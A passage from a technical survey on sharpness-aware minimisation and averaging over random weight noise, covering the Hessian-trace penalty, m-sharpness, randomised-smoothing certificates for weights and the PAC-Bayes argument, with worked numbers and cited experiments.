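4. Over many steps SAM visits all the examples equally often. The mean of their traces is the trace of the mean Hessian, so SAM reduces $\mathrm{tr}\,H$.

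The earlier pair of examples with losses $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ fits this result. The Hessian of their mean loss has trace 2 and top eigenvalue 1. The mean of their separate maxima is $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}$ times the trace, and the maximum of their mean loss is $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}$ times the top eigenvalue.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \rho$ would also produce the penalty $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$. To leading order, single-example SAM with a radius of 0.05 therefore penalises the trace as strongly as adding noise of scale 0.05 to every weight. In a network with ten million weights, that noise has a length of about 158. SAM's perturbations can be far shorter because each one points in the only direction in which that example's loss curves.

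### The four-dimensional experiment

Wen and colleagues tested these predictions on the toy loss $p\,y^2 + q\,z^2$ described earlier. Its coefficients depend on the two remaining weights, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = a^2 + 6b^2 + 8, \qquad q = 4(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

At the minimisers, the non-zero curvatures are $2p$ and $2q$. Single-example SAM treated $p\,y^2$ and $q\,z^2$ as the losses of two training examples. All three algorithms quickly reached zero loss and then moved slowly through the minimisers to different end points.

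| Algorithm | End point $(a, b)$ | Top eigenvalue | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch SAM | $(0, 0)$ | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss | $(1, 1)$ | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Single-example SAM | $(\tfrac45, \tfrac17)$ | 17.5 | 3.8 | 21.3 |

Each algorithm reached the minimiser that the theory predicts. The first two differ only in whether they keep the derivative of the uphill step, but they ended at opposite corners of the unit square.

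### Where the theorems apply

Both theorems assume a small radius, a small learning rate and a smooth, connected set of minimisers along which the weights can drift. They also require a loss that is four times differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks. The full-batch theorem also requires the radius to be much smaller than the learning rate. Practical settings do not satisfy this. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained a ResNet-18 with SAM radii of 0.1 and 0.2 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell during training. The single-example theorem does not need that condition, but it assumes one output per example and a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite output. Classification with the usual cross-entropy loss meets neither requirement.

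Neither theorem covers ordinary minibatches, which is the largest gap. Suppose two minibatches have quadratic losses $\tfrac12 w^\top A_1 w$ and $\tfrac12 w^\top A_2 w$ with different steepest directions. The gradient $A_1 w$ points along the top eigenvector of $A_1$ only if $w$ lies along that eigenvector. Then $w$ can't also lie along the top eigenvector of $A_2$, so the two gradients can't both align with the top eigenvectors of their own batches. Wen and colleagues leave this case open because it would require knowing how the gradient's direction is distributed during training.

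### m-sharpness

One can still say what the exact objective would penalise at intermediate batch sizes. Foret and colleagues introduced m-sharpness, which splits the training set into batches of $m$ examples, finds the worst perturbation for each batch separately, and averages the resulting rises in loss. Setting $m = n$ gives the ordinary worst-case objective. At weights that fit every example, m-sharpness penalises the mean of the batches' top eigenvalues, which lies between the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian and its trace:

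$$\lambda_1(H) \;\le\; \text{mean of } \lambda_1(H_B) \;\le\; \mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

In an extreme case, 50,000 examples have perpendicular gradients, and each example's Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, $c$. The full Hessian then has top eigenvalue $c/50{,}000$ and trace $c$. With $m = 128$, the mean top eigenvalue is $c/128$, about 390 times the full-data value. Real examples share directions, so the gap should be smaller, but SAM on small batches may still be far from the maximum over the full data.

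Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, computing the perturbation from either the whole training set or 128 examples. Only the 128-example version improved test error substantially, even though the whole-training-set version is closer to SAM's stated objective.

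Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that small batches help because they define a better objective, not because a single uphill step finds the maximum more accurately on them. The step does become less accurate as $m$ grows. In one CIFAR-10 network with $m = 1024$, 100 ascent steps found a rise in loss about ten times as large as one step did. But training with ten ascent steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error, and on CIFAR-10 it only halved the best radius. The advantage of small $m$ also remained without batch normalisation, whose effect depends on batch size.

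However, lower m-sharpness does not reliably mean better generalisation. In their CIFAR-10 runs, SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum, measured at $m = 128$, than plain SGD with batches of 128, but its test error was higher (6.80% against 6.17%).

### Using different batches for the two gradients

If SAM worked by lowering the maximum of the full training loss, any random minibatch should work equally well for estimating the uphill direction. Li and colleagues computed the uphill step on one minibatch and the descent gradient on another. This cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 80.48% to 78.30%, close to plain SGD's 78.10%. *SAMPa* (2024), which proposes a parallel version of SAM, reports the same ablation on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell slightly below that of SGD on all three networks.

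| Network and dataset | SGD | SAM, same batch | SAM, different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (Li and colleagues) | 78.10 | 80.48 | 78.30 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 (*SAMPa*) | 94.20 | 94.26 | 93.97 |
| WideResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 (*SAMPa*) | 95.71 | 95.98 | 95.50 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 (*SAMPa*) | 94.76 | 95.05 | 94.48 |

The expansion of SAM's gradient suggests why. When both gradients come from the same batch, the drift lowers the curvature of that batch's loss along that batch's gradient. When they come from different batches, the drift lowers, on average, the curvature of the full loss along an unrelated batch's gradient. In the example with perpendicular gradients, that curvature is $c/50{,}000$ instead of $c/128$, so the penalty almost vanishes. Random perturbations have no such link to a batch. When Li and colleagues ran the same test on an improved form of RWP, different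 batches gave 81.38% and the same batch gave 81.14%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, separated the two influences by splitting each minibatch gradient into a part along the gradient of the full training loss and a remainder specific to the batch. Perturbing only along the full gradient removed SAM's benefit and on several datasets gave worse accuracy than the ordinary optimiser. Perturbing only along the remainder did better than SAM. Accuracy also fell gradually when they enlarged the batch used for the uphill step from 128 examples to as many as 1,280 while keeping the descent batch at 128.

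The practical method estimates the full gradient by a running average of past gradients and subtracts it before the uphill step. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 80.88% to 81.29%. At twice the best radius, the gain was larger, from 78.83% to 80.30%. Optimizing the worst-case objective on the full data would require the opposite change, a perturbation closer to the full gradient.

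### Attempts to improve the ascent step

Three papers from 2026 argue that SAM's uphill step is a poor way to find the maximum or to reach low curvature, and each proposes a different correction.

Chen and Zhou plotted the loss around the weights during training. They found that SAM's gradient, applied at the original weights, pointed closer to the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the ordinary gradient did, but it was often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied over time. Their method, XSAM, tries 20 to 40 directions in the plane spanned by the uphill step and the gradient at its end. It finds the direction with the highest loss at a chosen distance and moves the weights the opposite way. The best angle in this plane changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 78.55% accuracy with SGD, 80.93% with SAM and 81.24% with XSAM, so the better search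 for the maximum added about an eighth of what SAM had gained over SGD. On ImageNet, XSAM's gain over SAM was 0.18 points. The search still used the loss on only one minibatch.

The similarly named *X-SAM* (Duan, Chen and Guan, 2026) concerns the alignment in Wen and colleagues' full-batch theorem. Duan, Chen and Guan trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 and measured the angle between SAM's descent gradient and the top eigenvector. The two were nearly perpendicular (80 to 100 degrees) for about 45% of training. This suggests that the alignment does not hold with minibatches, but the measurement is rough. They rescaled the gradient layer by layer and joined separate eigenvectors for each layer, which does not in general give the top eigenvector of the whole Hessian. The theorem also applies only to the late phase of training, near the minimisers.

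X-SAM estimates the eigenvector periodically and reduces the gradient's component along it. Duan and colleagues report average gains with ResNet-18 of 1.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100. Their explanation is less convincing than these results, because what they call an increase in curvature is actually the second-order change in the loss over one step.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* that SAM with a fixed radius mostly penalises the size of the gradient until late in training. They instead fix the predicted rise in loss at a budget $b$, which makes the radius roughly $b/\|\nabla L\|$, up to a cap. With $b = 0.05$, the radius is 0.01 for a gradient of length 5 and 0.5 for a gradient of length 0.1. They report consistent improvements over SAM.

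They argue that the objective no longer depends on the gradient's size, since the first-order rise in loss is now constant. That holds for the value of the perturbed loss but not necessarily for the update. If the update treats the perturbation as fixed, as SAM's does, its leading extra term is $b\,Hu/\|\nabla L\|$, the gradient of $b\ln\|\nabla L\|$. The method would then still penalise the logarithm of the gradient's size.

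### What a comparison of SAM with RWP can show

If SAM beats RWP with batches of 128, then perturbations computed from the current minibatch trained a better network than random perturbations of the sizes tested. This does not show that the maximum is a better objective than the average, because no theorem establishes which property of the Hessian SAM reduces at that batch size. SAM's advantage also grows as $m$ falls, and a smaller $m$ moves the exact penalty away from the top eigenvalue and towards the trace.

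Such a result also would not show that the trace is a poor target, because SAM may reduce the trace more effectively than RWP does with one random draw per step. Measuring both the trace and the top eigenvalue of the trained networks would help separate these explanations, but it would not establish which of the two caused the better accuracy.

A direct comparison would use many ascent steps to find the worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, average the loss over many random perturbations, and tune the radius separately for both objectives. Andriushchenko and Flammarion came closest by comparing random perturbations with full-data SAM. Neither method improved much on ordinary training.

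## Randomised smoothing and what carries over to weights

Randomised smoothing replaces a function by its average over random noise added to its argument. Applying it to the training loss, with the noise added to the weights, gives the averaged objective. Most of the theory, however, concerns other arguments. In optimisation, researchers use noise to make a function with corners easier to minimise. In certified robustness, they add noise to a classifier's input to guarantee that no small change to the input alters the prediction. Both kinds of result carry over to weights, but they guarantee less there than the shared name suggests.

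### Smoothing as an optimisation tool

Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012), in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, study convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line joining any two of their points between those points. These functions can have corners, as $|x|$ does at its minimum. The slope of $|x|$ is $-1$ or $1$ however close $x$ is to the minimum, so an algorithm can't tell from the gradient that the minimum is near. The fastest gradient methods need a gradient that changes gradually.

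Averaging $|x|$ over random noise added to $x$ removes the corner at 0. If the noise is uniform on $[-u, u]$, the average is $\tfrac{x^2}{2u} + \tfrac u2$ for $|x| \le u$ and $|x|$ elsewhere. Its slope changes gradually from $-1$ to $1$, but its minimum is $u/2$ instead of 0.

The general result has the same form. Suppose a convex function $f$ is $L_0$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L_0$ times the distance moved. Let $f_\sigma$ be its average over Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. Then

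$$f(x) \le f_\sigma(x) \le f(x) + L_0\sigma\sqrt d, \qquad \|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(y)\|_2 \le \frac{L_0}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|_2.$$

The first statement bounds the bias, the error that smoothing introduces, and the second bounds how fast the gradient can change. More noise makes the function smoother but increases the possible bias. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the bias is at most $0.1L_0$ in 100 dimensions and $10L_0$ in a million dimensions.

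Changing the noise does not remove this dependence on dimension. Smoothing with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $u$ introduces a bias of at most $L_0u$, but the bound on the gradient's rate of change is then $L_0\sqrt d/u$. In both cases the product of the two bounds is $L_0^2\sqrt d$. Duchi and colleagues prove that, for each of these distributions, the true product is that large for some functions, up to a constant factor.

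Their algorithm draws $m$ random points around the current one, takes a gradient at each, averages the gradients and shrinks the noise as it proceeds. After $T$ steps its expected error is at most

$$\frac{10L_0R\,d^{1/4}}{T} + \frac{5L_0R}{\sqrt{Tm}},$$

where $R$ measures how far away the solution may lie. Averaging more gradients per step reduces only the second term. On a regression problem with 1,600 dimensions, the algorithm needed about 1,610 steps with one gradient per step, 252 with 20 and 164 with 10,000. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few extra gradients.

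Duchi and colleagues treat the gap between $f_\sigma$ and $f$ as an error and shrink the noise to remove it. In training for flatness, the gap is the penalty $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, so the noise has to stay, and Bisla and colleagues increase the noise during training.

### Guarantees against input changes

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, found a way to rule out such changes using differential privacy, a method from data protection. Differential privacy requires that when one record in a database changes, the probability of any set of outcomes of a randomised computation is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it was before, plus a small allowance $\delta$.

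Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Adding noise to the image, or to an early layer of the network, limits how much a small change in the image can move the average score of each class. If the top class leads by enough, no change of the permitted size can alter the prediction. With two classes, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the top class needs an average score above about 0.77 for this guarantee to hold. The method worked on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, and no earlier certified defence had worked at that scale.

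Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the privacy argument with an exact one. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that an ordinary classifier $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Suppose $f$ returns class A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$, and an adversary shifts the input by $v$. To prove that the smoothed classifier still returns A, we need the lowest probability with which any $f$ meeting this condition could return A on noisy copies of $x + v$.

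Before the shift, the noisy inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred at $x$. Afterwards they follow the same distribution centred at $x+v$. The ratio of the new density to the old one at a point $z$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{v^\top(z-x) - \tfrac12\|v\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the shift. The most damaging classifier returns A exactly where this ratio is lowest, because those points lose the largest share of their probability. They form a half-space on the side away from the shift. Any other region with the same initial probability would contain points with higher ratios instead, and would therefore keep more of its probability. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing.

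The problem now has only one dimension. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse. A half-space with probability $p$ extends a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ beyond $x$ in the direction of $v$. The shift moves the centre of the noise a distance $\|v\|_2$ towards the boundary, so the probability of A is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

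This exceeds one half as long as $\|v\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 \approx 0.32$. The formula covers the worst case, in which a single rival class holds all the remaining probability. If no rival has probability above $p_B$, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, which is 0.37 for $p_B = 0.05$.

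The argument assumes nothing about $f$, which makes it easy to transfer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, since for any longer shift some classifier with those probabilities changes its prediction. A particular classifier can still be much more robust than its certificate. In one of their constructions, the prediction stays the same at every distance, but the certified radius can be made arbitrarily small.

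The noise is far longer than the changes it protects against. A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so noise of scale 0.25 has a length of about 97, which is about 300 times the certified radius of 0.32. The network has to train on such noisy images to classify them. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found smoothing ineffective without this training in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*.

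Larger noise certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used noise of scale 0.25 to certify correct predictions within radius 0.5 for 49% of test images. With noise of scale 1, they certified correct predictions within radius 3 for 12%. Accuracy on unmodified images was 67% with the smaller noise and 44% with the larger. Gao and colleagues offer one explanation for this kind of drop in accuracy. They prove that beyond a certain noise level, some labellings of the training data become impossible to fit.

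### The supposed link to robust statistics

The word "robust" suggests a connection with robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate some badly wrong data. In the 1960s Peter Huber, one of the field's founders, considered data that mostly follow a known distribution but contain a small fraction from an arbitrary source. He looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance over all such mixtures.

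Like the worst-case objective, that problem minimises a maximum over a neighbourhood, but Huber's neighbourhood contains data distributions rather than the weights in SAM's. Adversarial training is a closer relative of SAM, since it minimises the highest loss over a set of changes to the inputs instead of the weights. Gao and colleagues trace adversarial training to robust optimisation.

Averaging over noise has other sources. Duchi and colleagues start from convolution, which averages one function with weights given by another, and cite earlier authors who had noticed that random perturbations make a function smooth. Chen, Mazumder and Samworth (2023), in *A new computational framework for log-concave density estimation*, cite Lakshmanan and De Farias (2008) and Yousefian and colleagues (2012) alongside Duchi and colleagues as sources of the technique. They use it to compute a statistical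 estimator faster, not to protect the estimator from bad data.

The certified branch began with differential privacy. The operation was first called PixelDP, and Cohen and colleagues renamed it because their improved proof no longer involved privacy. Their review of earlier smoothing work covers defences against adversarial examples but not the optimisation papers, which suggests that the two branches developed separately.

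Randomised smoothing connects to robust statistics in two ways. Duchi and colleagues tested their algorithm on a robust regression problem, which they chose because it has corners. The smoothed version of $|x|$ given earlier is also, up to a constant, the Huber loss, which Huber had obtained as the solution to his minimax problem. But the shared formula doesn't show that smoothing came from Huber's work, and none of these papers derives smoothing from his problem. Robust statistics is therefore better understood as related to the worst-case objective than as the origin of averaging.

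### The smoothness bound for weights

Bisla and colleagues carry the optimisation result over to neural networks. Suppose the loss on each training example is $\alpha$-Lipschitz in the weights and its gradient is $\beta$-Lipschitz, so that its curvature never exceeds $\beta$ in size. Averaging over Gaussian weight noise then gives a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz with constant

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma},\; \beta\right).$$

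Like the input certificate, the proof relies on the fact that two Gaussian distributions with nearby centres overlap heavily. The gradient of the averaged loss at $w$ is the mean of the ordinary gradient over noisy weights centred at $w$. When the centre moves by $r$, the total difference between the old and new densities is at most about $0.8\,r/\sigma$. No gradient is longer than $\alpha$, so the mean changes by less than $\alpha r/\sigma$. The bound $\beta$ still holds because the gradient at every noisy point changes by at most $\beta r$.

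Neither step uses convexity or the number of weights. Convexity is needed only for the claim that averaging never lowers the loss. Without it, the averaged loss can be higher or lower than the original, but still by at most $\alpha\sigma\sqrt d$.

The bound improves on $\beta$ only if $\sigma > \alpha/\beta$. For a loss with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, noise of scale 0.005 leaves the bound on curvature at 100, while noise of scale 0.05 lowers it to 20. Bisla and colleagues show that if the noise is scaled to each filter, the smallest noise scale in the network replaces $\sigma$. A single filter with very small weights can therefore make the bound useless.

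The larger difficulty is the assumption of a finite $\alpha$. A network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, so its gradient can grow without limit as the weights grow. The two-weight example already shows what can go wrong. Without the ReLU its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ for all $a$ and $b$, and averaging over independent noise gives exactly

$$\tfrac12(ab-1)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}(a^2+b^2) + \frac{\sigma^4}{2}.$$

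Here averaging is the same as adding an ordinary penalty on large weights, which raises both eigenvalues of the Hessian by $\sigma^2$ at every point. The averaged loss therefore curves upwards more than the original, but the penalty favours solutions with $a$ and $b$ equal in size, which are the flattest. Since an averaged objective can favour flat solutions without being smoother than the original loss, the smoothness bound cannot be the general reason averaging finds flat minima.

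The convergence guarantee of Duchi and colleagues, however, requires convexity, and network losses are not convex. Smoothing the loss may therefore make gradient steps more reliable without leading them to the best solution. If the noise is held fixed, the steps can also approach a minimum of the smoothed loss where the original loss is high, as can happen with $(\theta^2-1)^2$.

### A certificate for shifted weights

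The certification argument also applies to weights, because it doesn't require the noisy input to be an image. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the argument for any function with a yes-or-no output and uses it to certify models against tampering with training labels.

Two papers have applied randomised smoothing to weights. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) certify that nobody can remove a model's watermark without moving the weights by more than a known distance. The watermark helps the model's creators protect their rights to it. Chen and colleagues use smoothing to bound how much a large language model's abilities can degrade under further training.

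A similar bound for the error rate follows from the argument of Cohen and colleagues. It is a derivation from their theorem, not an experimental result. Let $q$ be the noisy error rate, the probability that the network misclassifies a randomly chosen example from a fixed dataset after Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ is added to its weights. Each combination of an example and a noise draw is either right or wrong, which is all the Neyman–Pearson argument requires. If the weights then move by a distance $r$ in any direction, the new noisy error rate is at most

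$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $q = 5\%$, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is $-1.645$, which gives the following bounds:

| Distance moved, $r$ | Highest possible noisy error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| $0.1\sigma$ | 6% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 13% |
| $\sigma$ | 26% |
| $2\sigma$ | 64% |
| $3\sigma$ | 91% |

This is a worst-case guarantee obtained from an average, but it covers only distances comparable to the noise on a single weight. The full noise vector is $\sqrt d$ times longer.

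In the earlier million-weight example, the worst-case radius was 0.1. Noise of the same total length has $\sigma = 0.0001$, so the radius is $1{,}000\sigma$ and the bound on the error rate is 100%. Enlarging the noise until its average penalty matches the worst-case penalty gives $\sigma \approx 0.0095$. The radius is then about $10.5\sigma$, and the bound is still practically 100%. A bound of 26% would require $\sigma = 0.1$. By the second-order formula, noise that large would raise the average loss by about 55, so the network could not keep the 5% noisy error rate that this bound assumes.

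Better training would not solve the problem, because the noisy error rate has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues point out that with 100,000 trials, even a classifier that never fails can be certified only to a radius of about $4\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. Certifying $10.5\sigma$ would take roughly $10^{26}$ trials.

Averaging may still give protection when the bound is vacuous, because the certificate has to allow for the most damaging function possible, one whose errors all lie beyond a single flat boundary. In the million-weight example, the worst shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.5 under the quadratic approximation. But calculating that figure requires the top eigenvalue, which cannot be determined from the noisy error rate.

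The same limits apply to large language models. Chen and colleagues argue that these models' stability under random noise makes smoothing guarantees for weights non-vacuous. For the model whose safety score survived noise of scale 0.01 in over 90% of directions, the formula above gives a probability of keeping the score of at least 61% after a shift of 0.01, and at least 50% after a shift of 0.013. This guarantee is formally non-vacuous, but a shift of 0.013 spread over seven billion weights typically changes each weight by about 0.00000015.

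Limiting the largest change to any single weight, instead of the total distance, leads to the same difficulty. If every weight may change by up to $c$, the total distance can reach $c\sqrt d$, so a certificate of radius $r$ covers only $c = r/\sqrt d$. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove that changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove this limit for high-dimensional inputs. No method based only on the class frequencies under noise can give useful guarantees for per-coordinate changes much larger than order $1/\sqrt d$. The proof depends on the dimension of whatever the noise is added to, so weights should face the same restriction.

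The certificate also covers the noisy model, while practitioners usually deploy the network without weight noise. Input smoothing avoids this mismatch because the deployed classifier is the smoothed one, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. Doing the same for weights would mean running many noisy copies of the network for every prediction.

Without that step, the guarantee gives no strict bound on the error rate of the deployed weights. Suppose a model with a single weight misclassifies everything when the weight is inside an interval of width $0.001\sigma$ and nothing when it is outside. Its average error rate under the noise is never above about 0.04%, but if the deployed weight falls inside the interval, its error rate without noise is 100%. With many weights, such a gap between the two error rates is harder to rule out by sampling, since almost no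 noise draws land close to the deployed weights.

The certificate also holds however the network was trained, so a model trained with SAM can have one if its error rate under noise is low. Minimising the averaged objective is a natural way to lower that rate, just as training on noisy images helps with input certificates, but the theorem does not show that it produces a better network than SAM.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) use "certification" in a different sense in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They apply a short series of SAM-style perturbations to a trained model and record the sharpness after each one. A cryptographic proof then lets an outsider check, without seeing the training data, that the model's provider calculated the sharpness correctly. The method does not bound the error rate at nearby weights, and the link between the measured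 sharpness and performance on new data is still mainly empirical.

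## The generalisation argument for averaging, premise by premise

The certificate for shifted weights bounds a noisy network's error on a fixed dataset. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the same kind of network's loss on new data. The main theoretical argument for minimising the averaged training loss is that it appears directly in this PAC-Bayes bound.

### From the bound to the averaged loss

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a model whose weights come from a random draw. The distribution of the draw, called the posterior $Q$, may depend on the training data in any way. A second distribution, the prior $P$, must not depend on them at all. Let $L_{\mathcal D}$ be the expected loss on new data, and suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Foret and colleagues start from a 1999 theorem by David McAllester. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

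$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\mathcal D}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same.

Now let $Q$ be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight. A draw from $Q$ is then $w+\epsilon$, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$ is exactly the averaged objective $L^{\mathrm{avg}}_\sigma(w)$. Let $P$ be a Gaussian of the same width centred on some $w_0$, such as the random initial weights. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at $w+\epsilon$ is

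$$\frac{\|w+\epsilon-w_0\|_2^2-\|\epsilon\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|w-w_0\|_2^2 + 2\epsilon^\top(w-w_0)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The divergence is the mean of this quantity over the noise. The term containing $\epsilon$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

More noise lowers this penalty but raises the averaged training loss. With 50,000 training examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and weights that have moved a distance of 10, the square-root term is 2.2 at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 0.22 at $\sigma = 0.1$. A value of 2.2 makes the bound useless, because the loss cannot exceed 1. A value of 0.22 is informative only if the network still works under noise of scale 0.1, and noise of that size would ruin the network in the earlier million-weight example.

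### How the maximum enters

Foret and colleagues centre the prior on zero and let its width differ from $\sigma$. The best width depends on the trained weights, which the prior may not use, so they fix a list of candidate widths in advance, divide $\delta$ among them and pick the best afterwards. For $d$ weights, the divergence is then at most

$$\frac12\left[1 + d\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{d\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

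Up to this point the proof contains only the averaged loss. The maximum comes in at the end. A Gaussian perturbation has length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so Foret and colleagues choose a radius $\rho$ slightly larger than that, which the noise exceeds with probability at most $1/\sqrt n$. Inside the radius the loss is at most the worst-case loss, and outside it is at most 1. Replacing the average by these upper limits gives their theorem:

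$$L_{\mathcal D}(w) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln n}{d}}\big)^2\Big) + 4\ln\frac n\delta + \tilde O(1)}{n-1}},$$

where $\tilde O(1)$ hides logarithmic factors.

The last step only loosens the bound. In the million-weight example, with $\rho = 0.1$, it replaces the average rise in loss with one about 9,000 times as large, without reducing the complexity penalty. Wen and colleagues draw the natural conclusion that the theory behind SAM in fact motivates minimising average sharpness.

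*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a bound that contains the top eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ multiplied by the number of weights $d$. The product $d\lambda_1$ is the largest value the trace could take, and in the million-weight example it is about 9,000 times the actual trace.

### The step from noisy to noise-free networks

Like the certificate for shifted weights, McAllester's theorem covers the noisy network and not the one at $w$ itself. To cross this gap, Foret and colleagues assume that noise does not lower the expected loss on new data:

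$$L_{\mathcal D}(w) \le \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\epsilon)\big].$$

They expect this condition to hold at the end of training but not at arbitrary weights. The theorem states it for noise of scale $\rho$, but the proof uses it at the much smaller scale of about $\rho/\sqrt d$.

For small noise, expanding the averaged loss shows that the assumption amounts to requiring the Hessian of the loss on new data to have a non-negative trace at $w$. This is much weaker than requiring $w$ to be a minimum of that loss, so it is plausible for an ordinary trained network. It fails if $w$ is at a narrow peak of that loss, as in the one-weight model whose errors all lay in a tiny interval.

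The bounds for the maximum and the average both need this assumption, so it gives neither objective an advantage. But it weakens the case for using either bound to choose weights, because the assumption then has to hold for whatever weights the optimiser finds.

### Scale and dimension

The penalty depends on how the weights encode the function. In the two-weight network with $ab = 1$, the squared length of the weight vector is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 9.1 at $(3,\tfrac13)$. If the prior is centred on zero and has the same variance as the noise, the divergence is $1/\sigma^2$ at the first point and $4.6/\sigma^2$ at the second, although the network computes the same function at both. Two networks may therefore have different bounds only because their layers are scaled differently.

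Noise proportional to each weight makes the averaged loss the same at both points. But if the prior has a fixed width $\sigma_P$, the divergence still contains the term $(1+\sigma^2)\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma_P^2)$, which is 4.6 times as large at the second point.

At a fixed $\sigma$, the simple penalty $\|w-w_0\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ does not depend on the number of weights, $d$. At a fixed total noise length $\rho = \sigma\sqrt d$, it becomes $d\,\|w-w_0\|_2^2/(2\rho^2)$, which grows in proportion to $d$. SAM's radii are far too small for the bound to be useful. For ten million weights, a weight vector of norm 80, 50,000 examples and $\rho = 0.05$, the square-root term in Foret and colleagues' theorem is about 54. With everything else unchanged, that term would pass 1 at about 3,400 weights. The bound therefore supports averaging over noise as large as the network can tolerate, which is closer to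 RWP's practice than to SAM's.

### Loose bounds and training objectives

Tan and colleagues describe existing generalisation bounds as often numerically vacuous or too loose to track the performance of modern networks. There are exceptions, including bounds that Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2017. But even a bound below 1 can rank networks wrongly. If network A has a true loss of 0.10 and a bound of 0.25, and network B has a true loss of 0.12 and a bound of 0.20, both bounds are correct, but minimising the bound selects B, the worse network.

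A second, looser bound might give 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, and minimising it would select the better one. Tightness is generally a poor guide to training objectives, since adding a constant to a bound makes it looser without moving its minimum. So although Foret and colleagues' theorem is looser than the averaged bound, this does not prove that the maximum is the worse thing to minimise. The proof shows only that anyone who justifies SAM by this theorem has an equally good or better justification for averaging.

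Neither method trains on the whole bound. Because the exact form of the complexity term depends heavily on details of the proof, Foret and colleagues replace it with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

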